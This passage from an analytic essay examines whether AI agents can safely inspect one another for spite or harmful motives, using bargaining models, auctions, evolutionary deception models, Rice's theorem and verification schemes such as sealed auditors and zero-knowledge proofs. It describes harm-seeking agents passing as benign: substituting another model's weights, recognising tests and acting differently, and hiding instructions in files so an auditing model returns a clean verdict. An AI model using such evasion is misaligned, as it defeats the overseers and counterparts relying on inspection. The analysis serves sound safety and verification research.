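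Daley does not estimate the size of the effect. If better analysis improved the detection of cheating much faster than it improved spying, the room for agreement would grow instead. Daley also thinks that designers could slow the loop by making the answer about compliance separable from everything else. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which itself proposes such a safeguard by adding verification devices to AI chips, acknowledges that current approaches would require transparency that could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology between rivals.

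Tools for reading AI models have the same problem, because a method that lets a target find spite in another agent's weights may also help that agent find out what the target fears, what it would concede and how to deceive it.

### Exposure to an agent that wants to do harm

An ordinary rival that learns a target's secrets will use them to get more for itself, and will hold back when a settlement would leave it better off. A harm-seeker has less reason to hold back. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, a spiteful agent minds the destruction of resources less when its opponent loses them too, and finds winning more rewarding because its opponent ends up with less.

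Suppose the two sides in the first section's bargaining example have settled in the middle of the range, and inspecting the target T then raises the other side's chance of winning by 0.04. An ordinary rival would still keep to the deal, but a spiteful agent with α = 3 would attack.

Some secrets would help the other side do more damage but would not make it more likely to win. These give an ordinary rival no new reason to attack, though it could use them to make threats. But the smallest share of the prize that a spiteful agent will accept rises by α/(1 + α) for each unit of extra damage it can do. With α = 3 and the same deal, in which T concedes 0.575 of the prize, the agent attacks once the damage it can do to T rises from 0.10 to a little over 0.13. If the damage rises to 0.20, peace is still possible, but T must concede at least 0.625. So a target that exposes itself to a spiteful agent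 has to protect a wider range of secrets, including ones that would hardly matter in a dispute with an ordinary rival.

Second-price auctions offer a formal parallel. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so each bidder normally does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. Fischer, Güth and colleagues, in *Auctions and Leaks*, studied what happens when the second of two bidders may see the first one's bid. Suppose the item is worth 90 to the first bidder, who bids 90, and 40 to the second. The second bidder cannot win without making a loss. If it bids 40, the winner gains 50, and if it bids 89, the winner gains 1. The second bidder gets nothing either way. The leak does no harm if that bidder still bids truthfully, but a spiteful one can use it to cost the winner 49.

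The first bidder can protect itself by bidding less, but it will then lose some items that it values more than its rival does. For example, if both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and a leak is certain, a risk-neutral first bidder that expects spite should bid half of what the item is worth to it. A target that hides its abilities or avoids useful deals because a harm-seeker may be reading it similarly gives up gains to protect itself, even if no attack ever comes.

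When Fischer and colleagues ran these auctions in a laboratory, some second bidders who could not profitably win spitefully bid just below the first bid, some bid their true value, and some generously bid very low, which helped the winner. On average, leaks made the second-price auction less efficient but did not much change bidders' earnings, because the generous bidders roughly offset the spiteful ones. A target facing a known or suspected harm-seeker can't count on that offset. Ordinary rivals can also do damage with a leak when they profit from it. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, a leak that is certain to happen halves the first bidder's expected gain in Fischer and colleagues' basic model, even if the second bidder is purely selfish.

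Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, asked which auction rules are safe from bidders who will hurt others whenever it costs them nothing. They required that truthful bidders never lose money and never gain by bidding differently. Only one kind of rule meets these requirements: the seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order, offers each a fixed price, and sells to the first who accepts. A losing bid then has no effect on what the winner pays. But if the rule must also treat all bidders alike, or never let a lower bidder beat a higher one, the only safe rule is never to sell the item.

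Aradhye and colleagues were thinking of cases like Israel's 2020 auction of 5G spectrum, where one group, Cellcom, paid 30% more than a competitor for an inferior bundle. Its chief executive said of the other bidders that "they chose to hurt us". Those bidders also compete with Cellcom for phone customers, so they may have wanted profit more than harm. Still, the theorem covers very mild spite, since its bidders will not give up anything to hurt a rival. Even against them, safety requires that a loser's actions have no effect on what the winner gets, and mutual inspection creates ways for those actions to affect it.

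When two agents inspect each other at the same time, a harm-seeker has already read the target's information by the time the target gets a result. The target can then deny it trade and further access, but the harm-seeker can keep a copy of everything it saw and study it later. The target is therefore exposed to every harm-seeker it inspects this way, but benefits only when it identifies one. The two sides could share their least sensitive information first and stop at the first bad sign. But this helps only if that information is enough to reveal a harm-seeker, and an agent's motives may be among the last things it shows.

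Openness may also help harm-seekers find one another. In the evolutionary models of the previous section, newcomers that can recognise their own kind can cooperate among themselves, and harmful newcomers could do this as well as benign ones. Agents that are spiteful towards the same group could use inspection to find allies and pool what they know about their targets. Agents that are spiteful towards everyone would make worse allies, because each would want the other to lose. This is a conjecture, and its importance depends on how many harm-seekers there are and how often they hate the same group.

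### Looking for a motive instead of an action

Arms inspectors look for an action, such as building a missile, while an inspector testing for spite looks for a motive. A state can decide not to build the missile. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring that would catch only some attempts can therefore prevent all of them, because the risk of being caught is enough to deter. A harm-seeker can't so easily decide to stop being one. If a test identifies half of all harm-seekers, the other half get through, although the prospect of testing might make developers train their agents more carefully. A motive test therefore needs a higher hit rate than an arms inspection to give the same protection. If more accurate tests are also more intrusive, the target has to accept more exposure.

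The other difference concerns errors. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors can miss an attempt to arm, but they never raise a false alarm about a state that isn't arming. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a compliant state may be punished anyway. Real arms control has false alarms. Daley recalls that in 1963 seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and that Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year while Moscow offered three.

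Inspectors who enter a building can usually tell whether it contains a missile, but an agent's motives are harder to establish. An agent may look vengeful when it merely understands revenge very well or punishes only to deter. A benign agent that agrees to inspection therefore risks both exposure and wrongful exclusion, which gives it less reason to take part.

### Watching conduct instead

Perhaps the target should monitor what agents do instead of trying to read their motives. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state with sufficient monitoring will detect and answer cheating immediately, so it doesn't matter whether its rival wants to overturn the existing settlement. A target could apply this to AI agents by watching whether they acquire computing power, copy themselves or probe its defences, whatever their reasons. DupocBot works on a similar principle. If only conduct mattered, the two sides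 could exchange records of it and keep their weights private.

This is a serious challenge to inspecting for spite, and for many harm-seekers it is probably right. The threat of losing a favorable deal can usually restrain a spiteful agent. But the threat works only if there is a surplus S to lose, and Coe and Vaynman assume there always is, because conflict leaves the two sides with less to share. This assumption fails for an agent with a strong enough taste for fighting, and no amount of monitoring will make such an agent want to comply. The target can still use monitoring to see an attack coming, but not to deter it.

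The warning may then arrive too late. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that A can react before B has armed very much, and they note that a capability needs more intrusive monitoring if a state can produce it quickly, on a small scale or under civilian cover. They expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships with a similar impact, and an AI agent's preparations would probably be more like cyber weapons. Daley points out that a monitor that discovers a forbidden training run only after someone has finished and copied the model is too late to give a warning. A vengeful agent might behave well for years and then attack with tools it acquired for ordinary work.

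Reading an agent's motives could give earlier warning than watching for preparations, because the motive comes first. This advantage is greatest with agents that no deal can restrain and that need little preparation to attack, but a target would also least want to show its own weights to those agents.

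## The case that harm-seekers will pass as benign

Reading an agent's motives gives early warning only if the reading is accurate. Once targets deal only with agents that look benign, harm-seekers have an obvious reason to look benign too. If they succeed, the target takes on the full risk of exposure and gets false reassurance in return. It may then be worse off than if it had inspected nobody, because it will lower its guard.

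### Why a useful signal attracts imitators

Economists encountered this problem in the models of preference evolution described earlier, in which a preference can survive because others see it and respond to it. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, objected that an agent could do better by displaying the successful preference while caring only about its material payoff. Others would trust it, and it could cheat them whenever that benefited it. A complete model would therefore have to let signals of preferences evolve too, and Samuelson warned that "all bets are off" once it does.

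Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, repeat the warning that signs of preferences can be faked. The usual argument that preferences are visible is that people give themselves away, for example by tightening their lips. Robson and Samuelson reply that evolution also produced these expressions and their connection to feelings, and that mimicry is common among animals and people. Heller and Mohlin (2019) quote this passage in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* as they set out to model how the two evolve together.

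Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) shows how a signal can spread and then fail. In its model, newcomers have a "secret handshake", a signal that doesn't reduce the sender's fitness. They cooperate with anyone who gives the signal and otherwise act like the residents.

Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier examples, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation still gives each side 2, mutual defection gives 0, and a cheated cooperator loses 1. In a population of defectors, everyone gets 0. If 1% of agents use the handshake, they average 0.02, so they spread until everyone cooperates and gets 2. But an agent that gives the signal and defects anyway gets 4 from every cooperator it meets. Its descendants spread until the signal no longer predicts cooperation and everyone gets 0 again. Robson accordingly found that the better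 outcome in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be reached temporarily but not permanently. In repeated play, however, he thought cooperation would ultimately be inevitable.

A developer's choices, like evolution, can favour harm-seeking AI agents that pass as benign, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 newly trained agents are harm-seekers and that an inspection identifies 80 of them. The developer discards those 80 and releases the rest. If a target repeats the inspection on the released agents, its hit rate will fall from 80% to zero, because the 20 remaining harm-seekers are the ones it misses. If the developer builds the next generation from the survivors, it may copy whatever made those 20 hard to recognise. A target therefore learns more from a test that the developer did not use for selection.

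### Imperfect signals and costly checks

Signals can still be useful if they are hard to imitate. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. His example was blushing, which may embarrass a liar but makes someone known to blush a more attractive partner.

Uno (鵜野, 2021), in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of Frank's paper, works through the model with numbers. Each agent is either honest or dishonest and gives off a signal. Honest agents' signals average 3 and dishonest agents' average 2, but random variation can raise or lower any agent's signal by up to 2. Two agents can choose a safe arrangement that gives each of them 2, or they can trust each other. If they trust each other, two honest agents get 3 each, but when one is dishonest and the other honest, the dishonest agent gets 4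 and the honest one gets 1.

The stakes are the same as in Wang and Wu's example, so an honest agent should trust a partner only if the chance that it is honest is at least one half. The signal that an honest agent should demand therefore depends on how common honesty is. Uno's distributions give these results:

| Share of agents that are honest | Signal demanded | Honest agents refused | Dishonest agents accepted |
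|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.0 | 50% | 14% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 65% | 2.0 | 14% | 50% |

As dishonest agents become rarer, honest agents sensibly relax their standards, and a larger share of the dishonest ones get through. When nearly everyone is honest, about 86% of dishonest agents pass, and they score 3.7 on average, against 3 for honest agents, so they multiply. When nearly everyone is dishonest, the few honest agents with very strong signals find one another, and honest agents score slightly more on average than dishonest ones, so neither type can drive the other out.

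Mimics can survive even if a check would always expose them, as long as checking uses resources. Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 4 points to an agent, being cheated is worth 0, and an agent can give up 1 point to make sure that its partner is honest. Checking then leaves it with 3 points. If a share h of potential partners is honest, trusting one at random is worth 4h on average, so checking is better only while fewer than 75% of partners are honest. Above that level, honest agents stop checking and mimics prosper, while below it honest agents check and mimics have nobody to cheat.

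In *The Rational Bully*, Friedman describes the resulting balance, in which the number of pretenders makes other people just watchful enough to keep that number steady. Living Economics, a teaching site, concludes from this that a society will have more defectors if character is harder to detect.

The figure of 75% depends entirely on the payoffs. In general, checking is worthwhile when the share of mimics exceeds the loss from making a check divided by the loss from being cheated. That threshold is one in four here, but it would be one in 400 if a harm-seeker could do damage worth 400. Mutual inspection adds the loss from exposure to the loss from making a check. If that doubled the total, the share of mimics that targets would tolerate without checking would also double.

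This balance also depends on mimics multiplying when they succeed. Harm-seekers might instead appear at a fixed rate because of accidents in training. If so, their numbers would not grow just because targets had stopped checking, although each one could attack more easily.

Scrutiny and manipulation can also both improve. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes Frank's later argument that natural selection will favor more investment in scrutiny when cheats do more damage, and adds that investment in manipulation should similarly grow with the gains from cheating. The resulting arms race might end in a standoff, or one ability could outpace the other.

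### When deception pays

Heller and Mohlin worked out when deception is easy enough to destroy cooperation. In their model, an agent's type has two parts: its preferences over the outcomes of a game, and its level of sophistication, a whole number starting at 1. Level 1 doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, and each higher level reduces it more. When agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. Agents of the same level never deceive each other.

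In this model, a successful deceiver sees its victim's preferences and chooses what the victim will believe about the deceiver's next move. The victim then plays a best reply to that belief, judged by its own preferences. Heller and Mohlin call the result a deception equilibrium. The deceiver gets the pair of strategies it likes most among those in which the victim's strategy is a best reply to something the deceiver might have done. In a prisoner's dilemma, no lie can make a purely selfish agent cooperate, because defecting is best for it whatever it believes, so a deceiver can only exploit agents that are willing to cooperate with somebody.

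Without deception, the agents see each other's preferences correctly and play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences. Types with higher payoffs, after a deduction for sophistication, become more common. A population is stable if all its types have the same payoff after this deduction and no small group of newcomers can get a higher one.

The most sophisticated agents in a stable population must play efficiently with one another, maximising their combined material payoff. Otherwise newcomers could displace them, as in Robson's handshake. Heller and Mohlin show that in nearly all games this extends to the whole population, and everyone must play the same efficient action. Sophistication then lowers an agent's payoff without bringing any advantage, so less sophisticated agents take over. The stable population therefore consists entirely of naive agents, which are safe from newcomers only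 if deceiving them brings no gain.

Let g be the most an agent can gain by deviating when everyone else plays efficiently. A newcomer at level n pays k for its sophistication and deceives a naive agent with probability q. When deception fails, it can still cooperate and earn what everyone else does. It comes out ahead if

q × g > k, or equivalently g > k/q.

Heller and Mohlin call the smallest value of k/q across all levels the effective cost of deception. They prove that an efficient outcome can be stable only if g is no greater than this cost. This condition is enough for stability if the game also has a punishment action, which keeps an opponent below the efficient payoff whatever the opponent does. Defecting is such an action in the prisoner's dilemma.

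In the example above, an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 4 instead of 2, so g is 2. Suppose sophistication has a cost of 1. If it lets an agent deceive others 40% of the time, the effective cost is 1/0.4 = 2.5, and cooperation is stable because a deceiver gains only 0.8 on average, less than the cost of 1. If deception works 80% of the time, the effective cost falls to 1.25, the average gain rises to 1.6, and cooperation collapses. With these payoffs, the threshold is a success rate of 50%.

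A population also has to be safe against deceivers at every level of sophistication. If a higher level costs 1.5 and works 80% of the time, its effective cost is 1.5 / 0.8 = 1.875, which is low enough for cooperation to fail even if the lower-cost method works only 40% of the time. Resisting many clumsy mimics teaches a target little about more sophisticated ones.

When deception is too easy, nearly all games have no stable population. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such populations might cycle forever between naive cooperation and a state in which agents of differing sophistication play inefficiently. If so, a long peace would not be evidence that detection works, because the population would be most naive just before deceivers returned.

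The agents can also defend themselves, but only if they care about whom they are playing with. Heller and Mohlin's main model leaves this out, but an extension gives agents the type-dependent preferences that Herold and Kuzmics introduced. Suppose that level 2 costs every resident 1, and that a deceiver needs level 3, which costs 2.5, to fool them 60% of the time. The deceiver's extra cost is 1.5, which divided by 0.6 gives an effective cost of 2.5, so cooperation survives. Residents also have to defect against naive agents that would cooperate, since otherwise those agents would avoid the cost of sophistication and spread. This keeps vigilance from dying out when there are no attackers. But vigilance uses up half of what residents gain from cooperation, and they exclude harmless agents for not being vigilant.

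This extension doesn't always protect less sophisticated agents. In some games, Heller and Mohlin find stable populations in which agents cooperate with their equals and permanently exploit those below them. The exploiters do no better overall, because their gains only offset the payoff they lose by being more sophisticated.

Some of the model's assumptions favour deceivers. Victims can't learn from experience that certain stories are usually lies, and a deceiver always knows whether it has succeeded. Heller and Mohlin expect populations that are stable under these conditions to stay stable if deception is weaker. Other assumptions favour the residents, particularly the assumption that everyone sees true preferences whenever deception fails. When Heller and Mohlin allow even a small chance that an agent sees nothing useful, cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma is no longer stable,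 however much deception burdens the deceiver. This result covers agents whose preferences concern only outcomes, not discriminating agents like those in Herold and Kuzmics's work.

### How much a harm-seeker would pay to hide

Heller and Mohlin's mimics succeed by earning more than the agents around them. A harm-seeker also values the damage it does, so it might give up earnings for a disguise that a profit-seeker would reject.

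In the same example, suppose a spiteful agent's utility is its own payoff minus α times the target's, as in the bargaining model in the first section. Mutual cooperation gives it 2 − 2α. If it deceives the target, it gets 4 and the target gets −1, for a utility of 4 + α. Successful deception therefore gains it 2 + 3α over cooperation, compared with 2 for an ordinary agent. If a disguise lowers the agent's utility by 1 and works 40% of the time, an ordinary agent won't use it, but a spiteful agent will if α is above one-sixth. At α = 3, a spiteful agent would use a disguise that worked just 10% of the time.

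With a 40% success rate, such an agent averages a material payoff of 1.8 by hiding, while honest cooperators earn 2, so agents like it should become rarer over time. But that doesn't protect a target that meets one now, which matters especially if a single attack could be devastating. Heller and Mohlin's condition predicts whether deceptive types will spread, not whether an existing harm-seeker will try to deceive. It is therefore more useful for populations of agents that developers copy and replace many times than for an encounter between two powerful systems.

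Hiding can also work against a harm-seeker's own goals. To look benign, it may have to cooperate for a long time, and every exchange benefits the agent it wants to hurt. An agent that values conflict has to go without it while it waits. Hiding is therefore most attractive to a patient harm-seeker that expects one large opportunity, and less attractive to one that wants to do small amounts of harm often. A vengeful agent that nobody has yet wronged may not need to pretend, because even its current thoughts may be mostly benign.

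### What an inspector can establish about a program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how well an inspector can check agents that are programs, even though they seem easier to check than people because the inspector can read them directly. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

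Suppose an inspector had a procedure that could always determine whether a program would ever attack. For any harmless calculation, someone could write a program that runs the calculation and then attacks. The inspector could find out whether the calculation ever finishes by checking whether this program ever attacks. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation, so the inspector's procedure can't exist either.

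Rice's theorem limits inspection less than it may seem to, because it rules out only methods that always give a correct yes or no. An inspector can still prove that many particular programs are safe and decline to judge the rest. It can also require agents to be written in a restricted form that makes such proofs possible. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a language model that must stop after a fixed number of steps, because in principle an inspector could run the model on every permitted input.

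In practice, a model has far too many possible inputs for testing to cover more than a tiny share. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^47 different inputs just ten items long, and real inputs can be thousands of times longer. The inspector has to infer the model's behavior on the rest from its structure or internal states, which is an empirical problem that Rice's theorem does not address. The theorem also does not cover motives. Two programs can behave identically in every situation that ever arises, although one refrains from attacking because it is benign and the other because it never gets a good opportunity.

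### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

A harm-seeker might hand over a benign agent's weights in place of its own, and even an inspector who understood them perfectly would then be examining the wrong program. The models in which programs read each other's source code generally assume that the code is genuine, as does Clifton's suggestion that AI systems could let their counterparts inspect copies of them.

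In Heller and Mohlin's terms, deception could become very easy if an agent can present another agent's weights as its own. It would need only a benign model's weights, which many developers publish for free, whereas an agent that presents its own weights has to be hard to read, which may take great sophistication. If nothing ties the inspected copy to the agent that will act, even a perfect method for reading motives gives no protection.

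Part of the solution is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Matching fingerprints show that two files are the same, but not which file a machine is running. To establish that, the inspector could examine the machine the agent is communicating from, or rely on a chip that records what the machine has loaded and signs the record with a key the agent can't reach. A third party could also run the agent on its own server and keep a history of changes. In each case the inspector has to trust something other than the agent, such as the chip's manufacturer or the company that runs the server.

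Even a genuine copy of the agent gives the target only part of the information it needs. Further training may change the agent after the inspection. Its instructions and stored memories also affect its behaviour, so the inspector needs to see those as well as the weights. The agent might have other copies that nobody has inspected, including some that are not running. If the inspector runs a copy to see what it does, the copy might recognise the test and behave differently.

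Stronger checks can also put the inspected agent at greater risk. Full access to the machine running it might let a hostile inspector copy, alter or delete it, which is especially dangerous for an agent with no copies elsewhere. A third party trusted by both sides can reduce this risk, but rivals may struggle to find one.

### Refusing whatever cannot be verified

A target doesn't have to identify every mimic, because it can follow DupocBot's rule and cooperate only when it has proof that the other agent will cooperate too. Harm-seekers then gain nothing from being hard to read, and the target refuses any agent whose code might not be genuine.

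Refusal can also deter ordinary cheats. In the example with a gain of 2, Heller and Mohlin's deceivers can fall back on cooperation when deception fails. If the target instead refuses to deal with any agent it catches, both sides get 0, and a deceiver that succeeds with probability q averages 4q − 1. That exceeds the honest payoff of 2 only if q is above 75%, compared with 50% without refusal.

The threat of being refused is less effective against spiteful agents. At α = 1, mutual cooperation on equal terms gives a spiteful agent a utility of 0, because it dislikes the target's gain as much as it enjoys its own. Being refused also gives it 0, so it loses nothing by being caught and will attempt any deception that works more than 20% of the time. If α is above 1, it would rather be refused than cooperate on those terms. The target can still protect itself by refusing such an agent, but it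 can't rely on the threat of refusal to deter the agent from trying.

This policy also turns away benign agents. In Uno's version of Frank's model, a target that wants to accept no dishonest agents must demand a signal of at least 4, which also excludes about 86% of honest agents. If 10 agents in 1,000 were dishonest, the target would refuse about 849 honest agents to keep out the 10 dishonest ones. That would be better than trusting everyone only if one attack did more damage than losing about 85 good partnerships.

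This drawback would shrink if benign agents became easier to verify. But once agents are admitted for showing a particular sign of good character, harm-seekers have a reason to acquire it too. DupocBot is safer in this respect because it requires proof of how the other agent will behave, which protects the target whatever that agent's motives are.

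## The case for inspection that reports only a verdict

A target that demands proof of an agent's intentions will usually have to prove its own in return. If it hands over its code or weights to do so, it reveals much more than the other side needs to know. Verdict-only inspection passes on an agreed answer, such as "no spite found", and withholds everything else. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) expresses the underlying hope that new tools could make rules for AI credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. The theory of such inspection is well developed, but mostly for agents that would rather reach a deal than fight.

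### Disclosure tied to a promise

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which fear of exposure causes a war. Country A offers country B a share of a disputed territory, and B either accepts or fights. A doesn't know whether B's army is weak or strong. B also has a weak point in one of two places, and A doesn't know which. If B lets inspectors in to prove its strength, they will find the weak point too.

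As an illustration, suppose that war costs each side 0.1 of the territory's value and that B wins with probability 0.4 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. A weak B will then accept 0.3, while a strong B needs 0.6. An earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), gives the condition under which A gambles on the lower offer. If q is the probability that B is strong, p_S and p_W are B's chances of winning when strong and weak, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' losses from war, A makes the low offer when

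q < (p_S − p_W)/(p_S − p_W + c_A + c_B).

Here that means whenever q is below 0.6. A strong B then fights and gets 0.6 on average. It could get 0.6 without a war by admitting inspectors, but A would learn where to strike. If a successful strike takes 0.1 from B, B ends up with 0.5, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

B can avoid this by disclosing everything only after A commits to give B a share equal to B's chance of winning and not to exploit the weak point. A strong B then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and A gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from fighting a strong B. A weak B gets only 0.4 and would like to pass as strong, so the scheme works only if nobody can disclose a false type, as the model assumes.

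The general model allows any number of players. Each player has a type that only it knows, and all players start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. Each submits a device that reads the other devices and determines what the player will do and who will learn the player's type. If all the devices match, the players disclose their types to each other and carry out the agreed outcome. If one player submits a different device, the others disclose nothing to that player and keep its payoff as low as they can.

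DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can support any achievable outcome in which each player, whatever its type, expects to do at least as well as it would if the others punished it and kept their types secret. That includes any efficient outcome (one where nobody could gain without someone else losing) that meets this condition. Peters and Szentes earlier designed devices that disclose unconditionally and punish anyone who doesn't do the same, but these leave the punisher open to exploitation.

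### Copies that inspect each other

In that solution, A learns where the weak point is, and only its commitment stops it from attacking. B could instead prevent A from learning the location. In Clifton's version of the example, the secret is a military technology, and the two agents send copies of themselves to inspect each other. B's copy could show the technology to A's copy, which could work out that B would win 70% of the time, and A itself would learn only that figure.

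DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The agents don't need a mediator, but they must trust the box and know that each has sent a true copy.

If B could prove its strength separately, the box would be unnecessary, because a strong B would disclose its strength anyway, by the unravelling argument. But DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that a neural network may have no separate modules, so an agent may be unable to show one part of itself without showing the rest. The box avoids this problem by letting the copies see everything but report very little.

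DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how programs that simulate one another could serve as the devices. As in Cooper and colleagues' simulating programs, each has a small probability ε of cooperating or disclosing unconditionally. A program that deviates can gain at most

u × [(1 − ε)^−2 − 1],

where u is the largest payoff any player can get. With ε at 0.01, this is about 2% of u. That may be negligible in a trade dispute, but u could be enormous for a harm-seeker that places a very high value on one devastating attack. An agent that wants only the target's secrets also has about a 1% chance of getting them each time, or 63% over 100 independent meetings.

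*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. DiGiovanni and Clifton largely agree. They describe their model as an ideal that no current AI system meets, and doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

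### If one side is a harm-seeker

The theorem doesn't depend on the reasons for the players' preferences, so it also covers spiteful agents. In the first section's bargaining example, a spiteful agent with α = 3 and its target could both accept any division that gave the agent between 0.55 and 0.60 of the prize. Conditional disclosure would help them find that range. But if an agent's taste for fighting is so strong that no division is acceptable to both, the theorem still holds but no longer provides a way to peace. War is then efficient in the technical sense that ending it would make one side worse off.

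The target can still withhold its secrets from an agent that won't submit a matching device. It can also learn that no deal is possible, either because the copies report this or because the other agent refuses to enter the box. A refusal should be more informative than under full mutual inspection, because benign agents have less to fear from an inspection that reports only a verdict. But the target can no longer rely on punishment as a deterrent, because an agent that values conflict may welcome the fight.

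Secrecy also gives less protection against spite. In the war example, A doesn't attack blindly because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Suppose A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.1 if A guesses right, while A loses 0.08 and B loses nothing if A guesses wrong. An ordinary A loses 0.015 on average by guessing. A spiteful A also values B's loss, so it will guess if α is above 0.3.

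If a deal exists but commitments don't bind, a promise of restraint gives B no protection, because A can learn B's weak point, accept the deal and attack anyway. Filtering protects B better, because A cannot use what it never learned. But A might still break the agreement in a way that doesn't require B's secrets.

This limits how useful the theorem is for dealing with harm-seekers. If commitments are binding, any harm-seeker that accepts a deal has to stay peaceful, so the target has little need to know its motives. Motives matter much more when commitments aren't binding, but then it is unsafe to disclose secrets in return for a promise. A target worried about harm-seekers therefore needs a filter that works even if the other side breaks its word.

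### Sealed auditors

Daley calls the necessary property filterability. The system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore whatever else they see. The inspected party should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley considers it conjecture that monitoring large AI computing clusters could achieve this against a hostile state.

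Rivals without a third party they both trust could use a trusted execution environment as the filter. This is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), outsiders can verify which code is running inside, and researchers have explored using these environments for programs that run once and then verifiably delete their secrets. Deletion would address the earlier worry that a harm-seeker could keep a copy of everything it saw.

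*NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies the idea to an inventor who cannot show an invention to a buyer without risking theft. Without protection, the inventor discloses nothing and makes no sale. If AI delegates negotiate inside a fully secure environment, each side learns only what the final output reveals. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the environment erases the messages if the negotiation fails, and releases the terms and the invention's details together if it succeeds. An inspection for spite would need a different rule for failure, because a failed test is the result a target most needs to know about.

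*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents a prototype of a sealed auditor, a language model that reads a private collection of files and answers a verifier's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tested it on the code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The verifier had to decide whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. When Rowstron supplied the wrong papers, the verifier answered no to both questions every time. With the right papers, five answers were less favourable than expected, but Rowstron checked them and judged them correct.

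The system was less consistent on matters of judgment. Three more questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers should not depend on which paper the verifier has, yet 18 of the 63 changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. Judging whether an agent is spiteful is probably more like answering these questions than matching code to a paper.

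The experiment tested the quality of the verdicts, not the security of the environment. Rowstron emulated the sealed hardware and used a commercial model outside it, so the model's provider received data from the files. Real hardware might not be secure enough either. In its *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states.

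An inspected party can also hide instructions in its files that tell the auditor to return a clean verdict. Rowstron cannot reliably prevent this, and relies partly on a signed record that would later prove the attempt. The record might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but not a harm-seeker that needs to pass only once.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that can prove that a particular model produced an output, that a developer carried out each training step on particular data, or that the training had some property. One method can prove that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. In principle, an agent could use a similar method to prove that it had passed a test for spite without revealing its weights.

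According to *Beyond Training* (2026), proving that a frontier model produced a given output takes orders of magnitude more time and computing power than is commercially viable.

Verdict-only inspection also has a theoretical limit when the test depends on someone's judgment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can verify all claims that a checker can verify only by consulting an outside source, such as a doctor or a laboratory. This holds even if the checker has as much time as the original computation took.

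The proof uses a huge table with one row for each possible secret and a random 0 or 1 in every cell. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and its secret is which row. A cheat could pick any row, pretend it was all zeros, and otherwise behave like an honest prover. The checker can catch the cheat only by looking up that row in the real table, which requires knowing which row it is. A check that reliably catches cheats must therefore sometimes reveal an honest prover's secret.

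Using a judge to decide whether an agent's reasoning shows spite could create the same problem. Chiesa and colleagues show that it can be solved by having the judge sign each answer. The prover then proves in zero knowledge that it holds signed answers supporting its claim. The checker learns nothing more, but the judge sees every question, including any secrets in it, so the target again needs a trusted third party or a sealed auditor.

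### Why spite is harder to check than a training run

The claim that a training run stayed below a threshold is about a finished event and a countable quantity, the number of arithmetic operations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every data cable into and out of a data centre and recording a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand that the operator send the underlying data to a privacy-preserving facility for checking. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a related design in which each side supplies machines that it trusts, reruns the declared work on them and compares the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that this check becomes pass or fail if the operator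 reports enough detail to reproduce its outputs exactly.

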